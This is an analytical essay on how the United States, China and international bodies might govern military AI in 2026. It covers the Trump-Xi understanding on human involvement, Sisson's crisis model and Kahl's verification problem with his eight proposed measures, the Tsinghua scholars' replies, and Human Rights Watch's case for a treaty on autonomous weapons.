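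Charlie Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, objected that the United States should not accept limits that international law doesn't require, because they could hamper its commanders. The objection has more force against a coalition than against a deal with China, because a coalition would limit its members but not China. Depp replied that a weapon with unintended behaviour or undue bias is not much use, so its owner benefits from the safeguards whatever China does. That seems right for testing and training. The reply would be weaker against a rule that kept an effective weapon out of service, but the declaration contains no such rule.

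The coalition has not drawn in China or Russia. China's endorsement of the Call to Action suggests that it doesn't refuse every multilateral text, but the Call to Action required very little. The coalition also relied on American effort, as Depp warned, and by 2026 Washington was putting more visible effort into its talks with Beijing.

### The 2026 talks

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Stokes and Remler proposed combining the two approaches. Trump and Xi could "refresh" the principles in the declaration and leave the details to military-to-military talks. Stokes and Remler thought military AI was the easiest part of the AI agenda to make progress on, because neither country wants a war to start by accident, for instance after one country's autonomous drone ship hits the other's vessel. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, was less hopeful that the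 two sides could reach a consensus.

Trump and Xi did agree to an official dialogue, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose as keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. In their July podcast, Hass and Edelman expected much the same emphasis, naming AI-enabled cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure and biological terrorism as the most pressing subjects.

MacCarthy and Schonander went further. They wanted technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, and advised against aiming at a treaty "or even shared norms". Red lines could come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Neither writer represents Brookings' Foreign Policy program. MacCarthy has worked with Governance Studies, and Schonander is a consultant. Their approach may be a realistic way to avoid another Geneva, but it gives up Meserole's original purpose,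 at least for now, because talks that don't aim to produce norms leave other states with nothing to adopt. Sun was similarly cautious on the Chinese side, preferring to build on the nuclear principle rather than rush into substantive military talks.

The autumn meetings mostly kept to this civilian agenda. The first session took place within the two countries' trade consultations, an unusual setting for discussing weapons, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in late September, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) did not mention military uses. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China center, wanted to begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for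 AI dialogue* (2026) reported. He valued even a thin official dialogue because it would show that Beijing's leaders had given their approval.

The incident channel could help in a military crisis, for example if an AI agent broke into a port's computers and the other side took it for an attack. But neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or which incidents it covers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

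Trump and Xi did discuss military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope unclear, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A commitment covering any military decision would rule out weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows, if involvement means approving each target. If the commitment covers only major actions, a general could comply by ordering an offensive and leaving every later choice of target to machines.

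Unlike the Lima statement, the understanding between Trump and Xi goes beyond nuclear weapons. But it is much less precise, and the public account of it comes from a television interview with the US treasury secretary. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

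## What do the scholars think voluntary norms lack, and what would they add?

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson, Kahl and their Tsinghua counterparts Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian discuss how the United States and China could govern military AI. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy posted Xiao's response to Sisson on November 18, 2025, so the paper dates from around then. The paper does not mention the Political Declaration, so any conclusion drawn from it about the Declaration is an inference.

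### Sisson's model of a crisis

Sisson wants to prevent AI-powered military crises, meaning confrontations between states that begin when a military AI system fails or a government uses one dangerously. She divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

Suppose a solar storm distorts the data reaching a surveillance drone near a disputed island, and the drone's software mistakes a coast guard ship for a missile boat (initiation). The drone then jams the ship's navigation (action), the ship runs aground and four sailors drown (effect), and their government sends armed drones (response). The software in those drones could fail too, which is how Sisson thinks one error could spiral out of control.

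The causes are technical or human. Sisson lists three technical causes: errors that engineers can identify, errors that they cannot, and natural distortion of a signal, as in the solar storm. The human causes are acts by a government that disrupt another state's systems, for instance by flooding a sensor with false data, or destroy them with a cyberattack or a missile. The government can do either deliberately, or its forces can do so by accident or without authorisation.

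The declaration deals mainly with the technical causes. Testing, training and the ability to switch a system off make failures rarer or shorter. But a government could follow every measure and still start a crisis by deliberately using a well-tested system to blind another country's satellites. Sisson distinguishes governance, which makes crises less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm once one has begun. The declaration contains almost nothing on preparedness, and has no procedure for two governments to follow after the drone's mistake.

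### Deciding what to govern first

Sisson argues that governance will last only if states first agree on a method for choosing what to govern. The declaration has no such method. It calls for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications", but apart from weapons, each state decides which applications those are.

She offers three ways to rank the dangers. The most familiar is risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. In an invented example, a surveillance system has a 5% chance a year of an error that starts a crisis, and the harm would be 100 on an agreed scale, so its score is 0.05 × 100 = 5. A command system has only a 0.1% chance a year of such an error, but the harm would be 10,000, so its score is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and by this measure diplomats should start with it.

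If the command system's chance of error is really 0.01%, its score drops to 1 and the surveillance system should come first. The order changes at 0.05%, or one crisis in every 2,000 years of operation. No military has nearly enough experience to tell whether a command system is above or below that line, and each software update makes the old records less relevant. Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate these probabilities. That is a serious problem for the method, because a guess about a very rare event can decide the ranking.

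Her other two methods don't use probabilities. One counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis, though analysts will miss some. The other ranks systems by technical maturity, with those closest to military use first, which depends on forecasts that soon go out of date. If the surveillance system is already in service, and analysts can think of 30 scenarios for it and eight for the command system, both methods put surveillance first, even though an error in the command system would do a hundred times as much harm. Sisson would let states combine the methods with a judgement about severity, which would partly correct for this. She sees no reason to trust any one method more than the others, but says governments should not use the uncertainty as an excuse for inaction.

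States may not need to agree on a method first. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use without one, presumably because the harm from a nuclear mistake is so large that nobody needed a ranking. A shared method would be more useful for less extreme cases, such as drones, targeting software and cyber tools, where the two governments have agreed on much less.

### Kahl's verification problem

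Kahl, whose Pentagon office produced the 2023 directive, calls Sisson's framework useful in his response to her. But he thinks that even if the two governments agreed on priorities, they would still have the hard problem of finding measures that are technically and politically feasible, and AI is unusually difficult to monitor.

Kahl calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". Software with military uses, such as a tool for offensive hacking, is likely to be in civilian networks as well as military ones, so finding it doesn't show what it is for. Within the military, an outsider can hardly tell a drone or satellite that contains AI from one that doesn't. Cold War arms control was easier to verify because satellites could photograph missile silos.

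More openness would help, but the access a rival would need to check compliance could expose a country's weaknesses or help the rival's spies. Kahl expects this to discourage governments from making such agreements.

For example, the declaration says states should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A foreign observer can't tell from watching a drone fly past whether its operator can stop it. The owner could demonstrate the shut-off at a test range, but this would only show that it worked on one drone, on one day, with a clear radio link. To know whether it would work under jamming, the observer would have to study the communications link and the code. An enemy would need the same information to shut the drone down in a war, so the owner has a good reason to refuse.

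### Kahl's eight measures

Kahl nonetheless argues against fatalism and suggests "no-regrets" steps that the United States and China could explore. This table's comparison with the declaration is not Kahl's own.

| Kahl's proposal | Closest part of the declaration | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| A joint classification of failures and incidents | None | A common vocabulary for what went wrong |
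| Shared definitions of dangerous AI-enabled actions | None | Agreement on what counts as disruption or destruction, and as deliberate or accidental |
| Exchange of TEVV principles and documented processes, but not code | Testing, and records that a state's own staff can audit | The rival sees some of the material |
| Notice of AI-enabled exercises, and a report on safety lessons afterwards | None | Warning before, for example, a drone swarm takes off |
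| Standard communications when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects | The ability to detect unintended consequences | The two militaries talk to each other about the accident |
| Protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes | None | A promise not to fake messages, and ways to verify voice and text |
| Human authorisation for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters | A responsible human chain of command | A person approves each use |
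| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command, control and communications | None | An addition to the Biden-Xi statement |

Most of these concern what two rivals do towards each other, while the declaration mostly covers what each state does within its own forces. Several would also help with preparedness. In the case of the grounded coast guard ship, if the two sides had agreed procedures for reporting an accident over a channel they both trust, one government might persuade the other that the jamming was a mistake before the other sends armed drones.

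The pledge on human authorisation is the most demanding. It would apply, for instance, when an American aircraft intercepts a Chinese one or one navy's ship shadows the other's. Read literally, it would bar a destroyer from putting its close-in defense gun in automatic mode during such an encounter, although Directive 3000.09 allows the gun to fire by itself. Commanders might want an exception for incoming missiles. The pledge would carry much less risk for an uncrewed drone, since waiting for approval might mean losing a machine but not a crew. Both militaries could still use autonomous weapons in a war.

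A pledge to give notice of exercises is easier to check than most of the listed measures, because radar and satellites can spot a large swarm that nobody announced. But an outside observer may not know whether AI or remote pilots were flying it. The authorisation pledge is much harder to check, since a drone that needs permission to fire looks the same as one that does not.

"No-regrets" may be a little optimistic. A detailed list of how a country's systems fail would help its rival avoid accidents, but also cause them. Kahl limits the danger by leaving out code, though this also limits what the rival can learn. None of the eight proposals includes inspections or penalties. Like the declaration, they are mostly pledges and exchanges, and Kahl acknowledges that verifiable agreements may be difficult to devise and enforce. The proposals would add more specific promises, made directly to the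 rival most concerned.

### The replies from Tsinghua

Sun goes further than Kahl towards formal rules. In response to Sisson, Sun calls for the United States, China and other leading powers to agree on "red lines", types of military AI that are off limits, and eventually for binding international law. Before that, Sun wants states to give notice of deployments, report after operations and run joint crisis simulations. Unofficial talks and United Nations meetings could build consensus gradually.

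Sun specifies how much human involvement different tasks need, but doesn't list banned applications. In nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attacks, Sun says a person should either approve each action or watch the system and be able to intervene. Some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually operate without constant human control, provided that they are reliable and people can trace what they did. This is more precise than the declaration, which doesn't assign different levels of control to different tasks.

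Sun also insists that human control has to be demonstrable, because in many systems the person only gives formal approval. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes one reported case. According to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had nominated as a target in Gaza, often checking only that the target was male. A human formally approved every strike, but to demonstrate that such approval is real, a military would have to show outsiders its records of who decided what, how quickly and on what information. Kahl expects governments to refuse this kind of access.

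Xiao thinks the main obstacle arises earlier, in the relationship between the United States and China. The argument rests on the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950. A state arms or protects itself because it feels insecure, others cannot be sure of its intentions and do the same, and everyone ends up less safe. Xiao sees this pattern in American export controls and investment screening, which Washington presents as protection and Beijing views as an attempt to hold back its development. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward".

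That overstates the case somewhat. Xiao praises the Biden-Xi statement as a valuable precedent, and the two presidents reached it without much trust. The argument also risks becoming circular, because governments want trust before they share information but need that information to build trust. To avoid this, Xiao proposes starting with academic discussion of a ranking like Sisson's and with cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as AI safety practices. Unlike Sun, Xiao uses "red lines" to mean sensitive areas where the two countries should accept that they cannot cooperate, and asks them not to keep expanding those areas. In the longer run, Xiao wants an authoritative international mechanism to regulate AI.

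In her reply, Sisson accepts that her model leaves out both the technical detail and the politics. She considers most discussion of military AI either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to guide them. She says her model is meant to be useful, not to prove or predict anything. It should help well-intentioned people prepare "when the time is right". This modest aim fits poorly with her earlier description of the problem as "necessary and urgent".

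### Human Rights Watch's case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, wants binding law now. Unlike the four scholars, it has criticised the declaration and the REAIM summits by name. In the June 2026 briefing, it credits them with raising awareness but calls them "limited to high-level and abstract language". It also worries that talk of "responsibility" could obscure duties states already have under international law. The declaration does say that military AI must comply with that law, so the fairer complaint is that it hardly explains how.

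The briefing, which covers targeting software rather than autonomous weapons, calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states have rules for it. It also recommends common good practice on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which is close to Kahl's proposal.

Human Rights Watch has more detailed objections to Directive 3000.09. Besides the waivers, the undefined "appropriate levels" of judgement and the lack of any ban, it objects that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and that it allows exports of autonomous weapons. The group also found that the 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force "against" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, whereas the old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to them. If a weapon correctly hits a military depot and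 the blast cuts power to a hospital, the damage could fall outside the new definition. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was supposed to broaden the term, and other rules on protecting civilians would still apply.

A Pentagon policy is also easy to change. In June the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive, which supports the broader point that such rules depend on whoever is in office. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had argued in March that the department's January AI memo had "apparently" removed the human-judgement requirement, but that is doubtful because the directive was still in place in June.

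Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, proposes a treaty with three main obligations:

- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force;
- a ban on autonomous weapon systems that by their nature operate without such control, and on those that target people;
- rules to keep all other autonomous weapon systems under meaningful human control, for example limits on where, for how long and against what they operate.

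The treaty would cover policing as well as war. The group supports the ban on targeting people partly on moral grounds, because it believes a machine that picks out a person by weight, heat or sound reduces that person to data, however accurate the machine is.

Kahl's verification problem applies to this treaty as much as to any pledge. Two identical drones might both search for enemy soldiers, one waiting for a person to approve each target and the other attacking by itself. The treaty would ban only the second, but the difference may be one software setting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) argues that a treaty would make interpretation more consistent and "facilitate enforcement". The first claim is more convincing because an agreed definition of human control would leave states less room to decide for themselves what is appropriate. Enforcement would still require evidence, and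 the accused military would hold the logs showing whether anyone approved a strike.

Past treaties without inspections have mixed records. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has held up much better, though armies may not have wanted those weapons very much and are more tempted by autonomous drones.

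Even so, a binding rule can constrain a country without foreign inspectors. Where courts are independent, military lawyers could reject a banned weapon, suppliers could refuse to build it, and a whistleblower could report a violation of law instead of a departure from policy. Breaking some of the proposed limits would also leave evidence, such as a munition strike far outside the permitted area. These pressures would be weaker in Russia or China, so Charlie Dunlap's objection to extra limits on American commanders applies more strongly to this treaty, which could rule out effective weapons.

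Nobody can verify compliance with voluntary norms either, so the verification problem is not a reason to prefer them to a treaty. It does help explain why major powers resist a treaty. Russia and the United States also want more freedom to develop these weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States has long presented voluntary commitments as the alternative to new law. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct for autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch says won little support.

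States confronted the disagreement in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the final night. By 3:30 in the morning, the draft used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, also blames the United States for weakening earlier drafts. The states got two more years to elaborate an "instrument" that may or may not be binding.

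Human Rights Watch had already recommended a forum that decides by vote. Voting would avoid the veto, but it could not make Russia or the United States join, so the treaty might at first bind mainly states that already accept its limits.
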